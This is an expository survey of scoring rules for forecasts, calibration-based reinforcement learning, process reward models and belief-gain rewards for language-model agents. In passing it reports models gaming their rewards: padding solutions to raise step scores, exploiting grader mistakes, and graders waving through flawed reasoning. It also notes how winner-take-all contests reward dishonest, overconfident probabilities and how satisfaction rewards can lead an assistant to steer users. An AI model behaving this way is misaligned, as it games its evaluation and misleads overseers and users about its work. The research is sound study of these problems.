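Suppose a patient has exactly one of three diseases, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. The patient has the first. The Brier score adds up the squared errors across all three, so the model starts with 0.81 + 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 1.215. A test then rules out the third disease but gives no evidence for either of the other two over the other. The model updates correctly, to 0.18, 0.82 and 0. Its score rises to 1.339, which is worse, even though it has ruled out a wrong diagnosis and raised the probability of the right one.

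Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, think the Brier score is not a good measure of accuracy because it can get worse when evidence rules out a false hypothesis. In their most striking example, the true hypothesis starts out a third as probable as each of its false rivals, and evidence eliminates the rivals one by one. If there are ten rivals, the score worsens from 1.03 to 1.125 as the first nine are eliminated, then drops to zero when the last one is, even though the inquiry made steady progress throughout.

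Real science may often look like this. In *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) work through several historical cases, using their own estimates of what a scientist of the day would have believed. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 ruled out the theory that the Earth moves through a stationary ether, the supposed medium of light. Hardly anyone then suspected that there was no ether, so most of the lost probability went to another false theory, that the Earth drags the ether with it. With starting credences of 0.04 for no ether and 0.48 for each ether theory, the Brier score worsens from 1.38 to 1.69.

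The usual reply is that the scientist could still *expect* to become more accurate and was unlucky. In the disease example, once the third disease is ruled out, there is an 82% chance that the patient has the second, in which case the score improves from 0.515 to 0.066. Averaged over both possibilities, the update improves the score from 0.64 to 0.30. Lewis and colleagues accept the mathematics but find it very odd to call the Michelson–Morley result a mishap. Another reply is that a scientist who ends up nearly certain of a falsehood really is worse off. Lewis and colleagues answer with studies that ruled out a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. In that case, the probability of the leading false hypothesis, that autism is entirely genetic, barely rises above 0.5, and the score still worsens slightly, from 0.555 to 0.562.

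Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, calls the case against the Brier score somewhat hasty. A patient with the first disease is now more likely to be treated for the second, which may support Park's view. Correct updates still improve the Brier score on average over many patients, so the elimination cases are not a problem when grading by average. They do matter when grading a single update. The log score is safer there because it depends only on the probability of the true hypothesis, which rises whenever a rival is ruled out and the others keep their proportions.

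### Calibration is not enough

People often judge forecasters by their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is easy to explain and plot, but a forecaster can have it without using any evidence. A model that gives every patient in our group a 0.10 chance of illness, whatever the test result, is perfectly calibrated, because one in ten of them is ill.

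The Brier score contains calibration as one of its parts. MacKay sets out the standard way to split it. In a form where lower is better, it is

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency of the event, and no forecaster can change it. Resolution measures how far the forecaster's answers separate cases where the event is more frequent from cases where it is less frequent. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each answer and the frequency of the event among the cases given that answer. The table applies these terms to all the patients, including those who test negative.

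| Model | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.090 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.070 |
| B | 0.090 | 0.020 | 0.087 | 0.157 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.087 |
| One that never updates | 0.090 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |

Calibration alone doesn't distinguish A from the model that never updates. A, B and C all give different answers after positive and negative results, and resolution doesn't depend on what those answers are, so resolution alone doesn't distinguish A from B or C.

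This is also why calibration can penalise useful forecasts, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns. A model that answered 0.40 after a positive test and 0.02 after a negative one would be slightly miscalibrated, but its Brier score would be 0.071, almost as good as A's and far better than that of the perfectly calibrated model that never updates.

A related idea has the same weakness. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a post from the forecasting site Metaculus, tries comparing a forecaster's Brier score with the score the forecaster should have expected if the probabilities it gave were right. Model B would do badly on this comparison, because its answer of 0.90 implies an expected score of 0.09 and its actual score is 0.54. But as the post points out, someone who answers 0.50 to every question expects a score of 0.25 and always gets it, so they match perfectly without any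 effort.

### Training on scores

A score that rewards honest probabilities can also train a model to give them. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its outputs receive, has usually given 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. That does not encourage the model to express uncertainty, since a lucky guess receives the same reward as an answer based on knowledge.

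Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR) has the model state its confidence along with its answer, and subtracts a Brier score for that confidence from the usual reward. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports that probability honestly, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². That is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by choosing its most probable answer and stating its confidence honestly. Across a range of datasets, RLCR substantially improved calibration without any loss of accuracy, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

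The proof that this works requires a bounded scoring rule. If the unbounded log score replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honest stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.50 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. A model could do better by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, which would earn 0.

That loophole disappears when the task is only to forecast an event, because there is no answer to choose. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, each with a different proper score as the reward. They tested each version on 965 new questions. Two of the rewards belong to a family called beta scores. One puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and the other on errors near 0.50.

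| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | −0.513 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | −0.519 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | −0.527 |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | −0.522 |
| Beta, near 0.50 | 0.173 | 0.095 | −0.554 |
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | −0.559 |

The share of test events that happened was 0.285, and giving that forecast every time would have produced a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model already did better than that, and training with each of the five rewards improved it significantly. In theory every proper score has the same ideal forecast, but training does not reach that ideal, and the scores differ in which errors they penalize most. The beta score that concentrates on errors near 0.50 produced clearly the worst calibration of the five.

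The order of the others is less certain. Turtel and colleagues did one training run per reward in their main comparison, and the Brier-trained model led the log-trained one by only 0.0005. If the two models' forecasts typically differ by 0.1, the standard error of that lead could be as high as about 0.003 by MacKay's formula. The versions also wrote from about 360 to about 2,700 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, so they did not all do the same amount of reasoning.

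Unlike that experiment, which gave the model its evidence, *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to find its own. The model searched a dated archive of news articles, gave its probabilities, and repeated this at later dates as new articles appeared. Each forecast received a Brier score against the final result, so the model could learn from the same event several times.

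On 230 events from the Forecast-Dojo test, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 after training, and the share of events for which the outcome it rated most likely was correct rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. On the FutureX benchmark, the Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.528. These scores are higher than in the examples above because many of the questions have more than two possible outcomes. A forecast that gives every outcome equal probability scores 0.771 on Forecast-Dojo, so the untrained model was only slightly better than that.

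Ye and colleagues split a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, from not finding available evidence, and a reporting gap, from not giving the probability that its evidence supports. The reporting gap is close to what a grade for updates is meant to measure. By giving one version of the model the evidence that another had collected, they showed that training had narrowed both gaps. This strongly supports scoring outcomes, because nobody had told the model how much weight to give any article.

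They also found that a popular training method can accidentally spoil a proper score. The method generates a group of answers to each question, compares their rewards, and divides the differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model's answers about our patient are all close to the correct 1/3. The Brier score varies twice as much between those answers if the patient is ill as if the patient is healthy. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference, so ill patients count for half as much as they should, and training pushes the model toward 0.20. The target keeps falling as the model's answers fall. Ye and colleagues, like Turtel and colleagues, leave this division out.

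### Winners and gamblers

Scores over enough questions usually show which of two forecasters is more accurate. In Aldous's simulations with 100 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by 0.10 beat one whose probabilities were off by 0.15 about 78% of the time. This does not guarantee that the winner of a large tournament will be one of the best forecasters in it.

The most accurate contestant in a tournament is not always the most likely to win. Aldous simulated a tournament of 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 0.3. The most likely winner ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

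In a large forecasting contest, the best contestants all give nearly the same probabilities and so get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants do worse on average, but their scores vary more, and a few of them will repeatedly err in the lucky direction. Suppose 100 events each have a probability of 0.50. A perfect forecaster always has a total Brier score of exactly 25. Someone who answers 0.40 or 0.60 at random averages a slightly worse 26 but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster, so among hundreds of such people, at least one almost certainly will.

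The paradox weakens when even the best contestants make sizeable errors, though the winner is still less likely to be among the very best than one might guess. Aldous also notes that the simulation unrealistically assumes contestants err independently, whereas real ones see much the same evidence and tend to err together. This is at least as true of language models, many of which have learned from the same text. The paradox gives more reason to distrust the top ranking on a leaderboard than to distrust scores. MacKay, who won a university tournament on the 2010 World Cup by 0.002 over 64 matches, estimates that a convincing win would need a margin of about 0.02 and concludes that the winner probably got lucky.

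Prizes for coming first also remove the incentive to report honest probabilities. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a hypothetical test, set in 2023, about American politics in 2025, when the presidential election could go either way. A model could guess the winner and base every forecast on that guess. Suppose 100 questions depend entirely on the election. A model that answers 0.50 to each is certain to get an average Brier score of 0.25. A model that answers with full confidence that one candidate will win averages 0.50 in the long run, but half the time it gets a perfect 0 and ranks first.

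If a model's luck is perfectly correlated across questions, 100 questions carry as much luck as one. Even if the correlation between any two questions is only 0.1, no number of questions can reduce the luck below that of 10 independent ones, which is too few to separate A from B by two standard errors. Graders can reduce the problem by drawing questions from unrelated subjects and different years, and by treating each cluster of related questions as a single question when calculating the margin of error.

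### Waiting for the answer

Gathering hundreds of independent outcomes is slow because many questions worth asking take months or years to settle, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one that answered. Researchers therefore often use backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened but that it supposedly has no information about.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes several ways that answers can leak. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model given this question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and the grader already has an answer. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, could be answered this way. Search engines can also leak later information. A search for "jan 6" limited to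 pages from before 2020 brings up American politics, an association that only makes sense after the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) use simulated worlds to avoid both the waiting and the leaks. They run a simulation, such as a city-building game, up to a certain point, then give a model a written report on the state of that world and ask it to forecast what will happen next. They replay the world from the same point 1,000 times with different random events. If a fire breaks out in 300 of the replays, its probability was 0.30, and a forecast of 0.50 has an error of 0.20 whether or not any particular replay has a fire. They score the square of that error, which is the second part of Aldous's formula with the luck removed.

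The experiments covered 24 models, mostly at low reasoning settings. In the city game, 23 of them did better on questions about events of middling probability than they would have by always answering 50%. All 24 overestimated rare events, giving average probabilities between 5% and 30% to events that happened in about 1.5% of replays.

Replays can also be used to grade how models revise their forecasts. In a strategy game, the models made a forecast, learned one true fact about what happened later, and forecast again. The correct new probability comes from the replays in which that fact held. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than 0.05, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they so often revised them by the wrong amount that their second forecasts were, on average, no better than their first.

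Most of the models' error seems to have come from their starting probabilities. After learning the fact, the models had an average squared error of 0.119. A forecaster who knew the correct starting probability and ignored the fact would have had an error of 0.015.

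## The case for judging each step

Outcome scores can show that model B's probabilities are poor, but not where its reasoning went wrong. Supporters of process supervision want to grade each step of the reasoning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a reward for the final answer does not identify which step caused success or failure. This is a serious limitation on hard problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) points out that most of a model's solutions to such problems contain an error somewhere, so marking one more of them wrong adds little information.

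Grading only the final answer also rewards luck. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem that asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model worked out that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the six and got the right answer, 12.

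Estimates of how often models reach right answers through flawed reasoning vary widely. In *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025), Claude checked a small maths model's right answers and found flawed reasoning behind 26% of them. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports very low reasoning scores for 66 of 996 right answers, or about 7%. The rate depends on the model, the problems and the strictness of the checker.

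Some questions have no outcome that can be scored in time to be useful. *The spectrum* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, contrasts a business adviser trained on decisions that look good in hindsight with one trained on decisions that look good to a supervisor beforehand. Ought recommends supervising the process for long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. Judging steps may also remove an incentive to cheat. Uesato and colleagues warn that an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction may learn to steer them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If each action is rewarded on its merits, the assistant gets no reward for that later effect.

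### How a process reward model learns

Judging every step by hand is slow, so researchers train a process reward model (PRM) to do it. A PRM is usually a language model that takes a problem and a partial solution and estimates the probability that the latest step is correct.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained their step-grading model on human labels. People read solutions to competition maths problems and marked each step positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first negative one. The training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To score a whole solution, the researchers multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, so a solution with ten steps at 0.95 each would score 0.60.

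Such labels take a lot of human time. Marking the solutions in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step-checking on harder maths, took people over 500 hours. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) avoids human labels by having a language model finish the solution several times from a given step. The step's score can be the share of these continuations that reach the right answer, or it can be 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. If two out of eight succeed, the step scores 0.25 by the first method and 1 by the second.

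Either way, the score measures how likely the step is to lead to the right answer, which is how *Math-Shepherd* defines a good step. A wrong step can still score well. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes continuations that fix a mistake and reach the right answer, so the mistake is labeled "correct". The score also depends on which model writes the continuations. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, found that PRMs trained on labels from a strong model overestimate a weak model's chances of success.

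In the disease case, labels of this kind would make scores depend on the luck of the outcome again. Suppose each model must finish with a diagnosis, and the patient turns out to be ill. If model A correctly writes that the patient has a one in three chance of being ill, most continuations will probably end with "healthy", and that step will get a low score. If model B wrongly puts the chance at 90%, most will end with "ill", and that step will get a high score.

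The two sources of labels also produce PRMs with different strengths. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the PRM trained on continuations was the best at choosing among eight solutions and the worst at finding the first wrong step, while the PRM trained on human labels showed the opposite pattern. But PRMs trained on automatic labels can come close to those trained on human labels at finding errors. *SCOPE* (2025) reports error-finding scores of 56.5 for a PRM trained on human labels, 54.4 for its own automatic method, and 31.5 for *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM.

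### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task, using grade-school math word problems. One version of their model learned to imitate full human solutions, and a second learned only from whether its final answers were right. The two versions had similar final-answer error rates, 22.3% and 23.5%. But among the problems each version answered correctly, the reasoning was flawed in 11.4% for the first and 19.8% for the second.

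The human raters often disagreed about what counted as a flaw. When both raters had to see a flaw for it to count, the rates were 4.8% and 7.9%. When one rater was enough, they were 18.0% and 31.7%. The imitator did better by either standard.

More surprisingly, when reward models were trained only to predict whether the final answer was right, their predictions matched human labels of individual steps 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels they were trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the models than working out the answer. They caution that the result may not hold outside maths, because in maths bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer.

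Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, a stronger model and far more step labels. Their process reward model selected one of many solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and 78.2% of the selected solutions had the right answer. On 234 questions from recent exams, its selections were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote.

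Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled test with smaller models trained on the same solutions, and step labels again gave better results. Outcome labels worked better when the large PRM judged whether a solution was correct than when a program checked only the final answer, which suggests that solutions with faulty reasoning but correct answers had made the program's labels less reliable. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the DeepMind result mostly to scale, because a small number of step labels had about the same effect as a large number of outcome labels.

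### Using step scores in training

Despite these results, reasoning models have since learned mainly from rewards for correct final answers, as Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) note in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. A program that checks answers takes little compute and is hard to exploit. A PRM is itself a learned model, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that PRMs can be biased and miscalibrated, and that models can learn to exploit their mistakes.

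Step rewards can still help. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) trained models on logic tasks that included abductive reasoning, or inferring an explanation from observations. Training on outcomes alone made the models worse at abduction than they had been before training. Giving 20% of the reward's weight to the reasoning steps reversed this decline. Abduction is closer to weighing evidence than arithmetic is, so this result bears more directly on the disease case than most results do.

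*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) reports a more mixed result with a very small model and grade-school problems. Rewarding only the steps that matched a reference solution led to 63.7% accuracy, against 53.8% for rewarding only the answer. But in a sample of 45 questions, the model trained on steps gave valid reasoning for 10 and the model trained on answers for 18. A reward that was 90% steps and 10% answer did best, with 27. The gap between 10 and 18 could be chance in a sample this small, but the gap between 10 and 27 is unlikely to be. These counts come from the paper's table and contradict its abstract, which reports that step rewards made the reasoning more valid. The model trained only on steps wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves, so rewarding each correct calculation did not produce a good overall argument.

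Ye, Yu and colleagues use a process reward model (PRM) to filter solutions before training, rather than to reward steps directly. A model writes several solutions to each problem, and the PRM scores their steps. Among solutions with right answers, the researchers keep those with the highest average step scores. Among those with wrong answers, they keep either the lowest-scoring ones or a random selection. The model then trains on the remaining solutions, with the usual reward for right answers.

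For a model with 7 billion parameters, the better version of the filter raised average accuracy from 49.9% to 51.7%. Adding the step scores to the reward lowered accuracy to 47.3%, because the model learned to raise its average score with long, repetitive solutions. The filter also reduced the share of right answers with flawed reasoning from 8% to 6%, according to Claude's judgments. But it is fairly imprecise. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning, compared with the roughly 50% that discarding half at random would have removed.

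### When the answer hides the flaw

A step judge should be most useful when bad reasoning leads to a right answer, since checking the answer won't reveal the flaw. Sun and colleagues tested this case by taking maths problems with sound solutions and creating 1,001 flawed versions that kept the original answer. In some, they removed a necessary step or shuffled the steps. In others, they deleted a fact from the problem, so the solution relied on information that nobody had given. For the rest, a language model wrote circular arguments in impressive language.

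Graders marked each solution from 0 to 3, and only a 3 meant it had no flaws. The researchers tested nine reasoning models, 195 people, three PRMs and Jev, a model that judges a whole solution at once. For comparison, the graders also marked sound solutions and flawed ones with wrong answers. The PRMs gave no marks, so the researchers converted their outputs into accept or reject decisions. The table shows the percentage of solutions judged correctly.

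| Graders | Sound reasoning, right answer | Flawed reasoning, wrong answer | Flawed reasoning, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine reasoning models | 90.5–96.6 | 97.4–99.9 | 25.2–83.4 |
| Three PRMs and Jev | 79.3–89.8 | 69.5–93.8 | 41.6–67.8 |
| People (average) | 83.1 | 80.3 | 74.5 |

The reasoning models could solve at least 94.7% of the problems themselves, yet OpenAI's o1 noticed only a quarter of the flaws in reasoning that reached right answers. Newer models noticed more, and Claude Fable 5 noticed the most, at 83.4%. People's accuracy dropped much less, but they graded only grade-school problems, so their figures are not fully comparable with the models'.

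The PRMs' failures are more troubling to the case for judging steps, because PRMs are built to check steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the best of them at catching these flaws, rejected 67.8% of the flawed solutions with right answers, but it also rejected 20.7% of the sound ones. Its rejection therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 as evidence of a flaw, weaker than the positive test in the disease case. The model caught 91% of the circular arguments but only 49% of the missing steps.

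Some of the missing steps may look too minor to penalise. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the solution goes from 40 miles to the correct 25 without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek R1 excused the omission by supposing that the student had subtracted "internally". A lenient teacher might agree, and people were also close to chance on missing steps. Leniency is a weaker explanation for what happened in a problem about toy cars, where GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a solution that relied on an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". The model also credited the student with an equation the student never wrote.

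Sun and colleagues call this answer confirmation bias. The reasoning models often solved the problem themselves, found that the answers matched, and then overlooked or explained away the flaws. To test whether the answer was the cause, the researchers took flawed solutions that each of four open models had accepted, and replaced the model's internal signals for the right answer with those for a wrong one. The model then rejected 52% to 86% of the solutions, depending on which model it was. Rejecting a solution with a wrong answer is sensible, but the model had accepted the same flawed reasoning before the change.

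They did not run this test on the PRMs, so their explanations for the PRMs are guesses. A PRM may pay too little attention to what came before a step, and so miss that the step doesn't follow. Labels from continuations may also cause this error, since a strong model can easily fill a gap in the reasoning and reach the right answer, which makes the step after the gap look correct.

A checker may detect that something is wrong but identify the wrong step as the source. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a mistake can look plausible when it first appears and cause a visible contradiction only later. Their method therefore also checks whether each step properly supports the next. This weakens the claim that step checking pinpoints errors, but it still narrows the search far more than knowing only that the final answer is wrong.

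### Validity and strength

Most of these studies use maths problems, where a step either follows from what came before or doesn't. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) includes a four-line proof that if A is true, then B implies A. The proof assumes A, assumes B, restates A, and concludes that B implies A. A checker can compare each line with a rule of logic, without having to judge whether the line is slightly too strong.

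A step from evidence can go in the right direction but too far or not far enough. Suppose model B writes, "One in ten of these patients is ill. Nine in ten ill patients test positive, and healthy patients test positive less often. This patient tested positive, so illness is now more likely than before. I estimate 0.90." The statements about the patients and the test are true, the inference is valid, and the estimate moves in the direction the inference supports. Models A and C could have written the same explanation and ended with 0.33 and 0.12. A checker that looks only for false statements and invalid inferences could give all three full marks, while the grade for updates gives errors of 0 for A, +2.89 for B and −1.30 for C.

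The checker could require B to show its calculation. B would then have to divide 0.09 by 0.09 + 0.18, and any answer other than 1/3 would be an arithmetic mistake. For medical tests with known error rates, strength therefore becomes a matter of validity. This doesn't work for Abigail's election news, because nobody can look up how much more likely an economic forecast is if the Republican is going to win.

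Small exaggerations can also add up. Suppose a model considers five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but treats each ratio as 2. A judge might reasonably pass each step as roughly right. The model's probability should rise from 0.10 to 0.46, but it rises to 0.78. Multiplying the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues do, would not reveal this, because the product estimates the chance that every step is correct and does not measure how much the steps err in the same direction.

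PRMs for other subjects mostly keep the same kind of labels. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers many domains, sorts steps into good, OK and bad. A step is bad if it is incorrect, hard to verify or off topic, if it does not advance the solution, or if it contradicts the known answer. The criteria do not mention giving evidence too much or too little weight. If model A wrote "this patient is probably healthy" about patients with a positive test, two thirds of whom are healthy, *VersaPRM* would label the step bad for every patient who turned out to be ill.

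Defenders of step judging can reply that these are faults in particular labels, and that a rubric can include strength, as the five-point clinical rubric described earlier already does. An expert judge could also reject B's estimate without a formula, knowing that a test with so many false alarms can't make a rare disease 90% likely.

The reply is right in principle, but writing a standard into a rubric doesn't ensure that the judge applies it. Sun and colleagues listed "logical leaps" as a serious error in their rubric and included a worked example of a solution with its steps out of order, but the models still missed many such flaws. Strength is probably harder to judge than a missing line of arithmetic. A judge of strength also needs some idea of how much the evidence should have changed the model's confidence, whether from error rates or from something like a panel of clinicians, so it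 faces the same difficulty as a grader of updates.

Judging each step still has the clear advantage that it can show why an update was wrong. A grader cannot tell from the size of B's update whether B overrated the test or ignored the prior, but might be able to tell from B's written steps. This assumes that B wrote down the reasoning it used, and Uesato and colleagues warn that a model's written steps do not necessarily represent its internal reasoning.

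## Rewarding steps that move belief toward the right answer

Someone who knows the right answer can grade a step without reading it, by measuring how much the step raised the model's probability for that answer. Researchers now use this grade as a reward for training agents, which are models that take a series of actions, such as searching the web or questioning a user. The method requires the right answer, like outcome scoring, but grades each step separately, like a process reward model.

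On a hard task, an agent may learn nothing from a single reward at the end, so it needs grades for individual steps. Training usually compares several attempts at the same question, and if they all fail, none scores higher than the rest. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards each search query for the information it adds, so good queries still get higher rewards than poor ones when every final answer is wrong.

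### Learning to play Twenty Questions

ΔBelief-RL, a method from *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to play Twenty Questions. The model asks up to 20 yes/no questions to find a secret word, and a second model answers them. The researchers trained two small Qwen3 models on 1,000 secret words and tested them on 433 others.

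After each answer, the researchers measure the model's belief. They take the game so far, add the words "Is the secret", and calculate the probability that the model would continue with the true word. The model never states this number. If b_t is the probability after turn t, the reward for that turn is

log(b_t / b_(t−1))

A question that raises the true word's probability from 0.01 to 0.04 earns a reward of ln 4, or about 1.39, and one that leaves it at 0.01 earns nothing. The reward is the confirmation measure r with the true answer as the hypothesis, so it also equals the turn's gain in log score.

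The reward used in training follows this formula, except that a turn earns zero instead of a negative amount if the probability falls. The researchers multiply this reward by 0.1, add it to a reward for winning the game, and subtract penalties for repeated questions, wrong formatting and long games. A weight of 0.1 worked best, and training collapsed at weights of 0.5 or more.

The table shows how often the models found the secret word.

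| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Rewarded for winning | Rewarded for belief gains as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 10.0% | 16.5% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 13.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, which has about 670 billion parameters, won only 14.4% of its games. When the researchers allowed 50 questions instead of 20, the larger Qwen3 model's lead over its outcome-trained version grew to 26 percentage points. The skill carried over to other tasks, with that model leading by 28.5 points in a murder mystery with five suspects and by about 11 points in simulated customer service.

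This is good evidence that the models learned to ask better questions, but weaker evidence that they learned to update better. The reward goes to the question the model writes, and the belief is used to measure how useful that question was. After training, the larger model's probability for the true word did rise faster. The researchers saw no such change in the smaller model, although its win rate was 8 points higher than that of its outcome-trained version.

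*Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* used the same kind of measure and found that Qwen3 models struggled to update their beliefs even when the questions were good. Auzina and colleagues found that the true word's probability rose steadily over a game, and rose more in winning games. Both findings can be right, because a model's beliefs can move steadily toward the right answer without moving far enough.

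### Whose belief, and which answer

ΔBelief-RL measures beliefs using the model it is training, so the measure changes as the model learns. *CIGPO* (2026) avoids this by using a frozen reference model, and Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, use a separate teacher model. In both cases, the reward measures how useful the evidence is to that other model, so an agent that found the right document and then overreacted to it would get the same reward for that step as one that interpreted it sensibly.

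Another difficulty is that a right answer can be worded in many ways. In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) sample 12 answers with the retrieved documents and 12 without them. A language model then groups answers that imply each other, such as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein", and the researchers add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. The reward is the log of the correct group's probability with the documents, minus the log of its probability without them. Rewarding any drop in the model's uncertainty instead would also reward it for becoming confidently wrong.

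Across seven question-answering tests, a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 34.6% with this reward and 29.9% without it. The 34.6% came from the best of five weights tested for the reward. The other four gave between 30.4% and 32.7%, so the usual gain may be closer to two points than to five.

*PRInTS* (Lee, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent untrained and instead trains a separate scorer to choose its steps. To produce training data, it has a model finish a task several times from just before a step and several times from just after it. The step's score depends on how much the share of right answers changes. This change is a difference between two probabilities, so it resembles d more than r. In use, the agent proposes four next steps and the scorer picks one, which raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 29.5% to 38.8%.

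More proposals per step did not always help. On one set of web research tasks, accuracy fell when there were 16. The researchers think the scorer began to rank steps that looked informative above steps that gave the final answer, so the agent kept searching until it ran out of turns.

Beliefs can also guide training without entering the reward. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) detect when an agent's beliefs have drifted too far from the true state of the problem and drop the rest of that attempt from training (*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*). This improved performance by up to 30 points on five tasks.

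### Adding up the steps

Because the log-ratio formula is r, its rewards for successive pieces of evidence add up to the reward for all of them together. For an ill patient with two positive tests, the rewards of 1.204 and 0.731 add up to 1.935, which is the log of the final belief (9/13) divided by the initial belief (0.10). The belief after the first test cancels out, which mathematicians call telescoping.

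Over a whole attempt, the formula's rewards add up to the final log score minus the starting one. The formula keeps the same standard for the model's final belief but gives each step its own share of the credit. *TIPS* builds on a related technique called potential-based reward shaping, which adds rewards along the way without changing which behaviour is best overall.

The total reward does not depend on the route, but each step's share does. One of Hu and colleagues' questions is which city the band behind the album *Love Bites* formed in. One document names the band as Buzzcocks, and another gives Bolton as the city where Buzzcocks formed. Together, the documents typically earned more than the sum of what each earned alone, so a model that reads them in turn will earn more for the second document than it would for that document alone, whichever one comes second.

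Some rewards for changing beliefs do not telescope. *InfoPO* (2026), for example, rewards an action according to how much the resulting feedback changes the probability of the model's next action, without using the right answer. *InfoPO* reports that large changes occur mainly on steps relevant to the task, but rewarding change alone can still favour the wrong kind of evidence.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows how this can happen. An agent wants to know four bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so there are 16 equally likely possibilities. It can learn all four bits at once, or it can learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The first option is better because it also reveals the fourth bit. The table shows what four rewards would give a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule.

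| What the reward adds up | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gained, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Squared changes in probability (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities (Hellinger) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Sizes of the changes in probability (absolute) | 1.88 | 3 |

The absolute reward is the easiest to check by hand. Each possibility starts with a probability of 1/16. Learning everything at once raises the true one by 15/16 and lowers the others by a total of 15/16, so the reward is 30/16, or about 1.88. Learning a single bit rules out half of the possibilities and moves their combined probability of 1/2 to the other half, so the reward is 1. The next two bits each add 1, for a total of 3.

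The absolute and Hellinger rewards measure how far beliefs move, and several small moves can add up to more than one direct move. The information and Brier rewards avoid this problem because, on average, they depend only on how much uncertainty remains at the end. For the Brier reward, this is the equality between expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty that Augenblick and Rabin use to test for rational updating.

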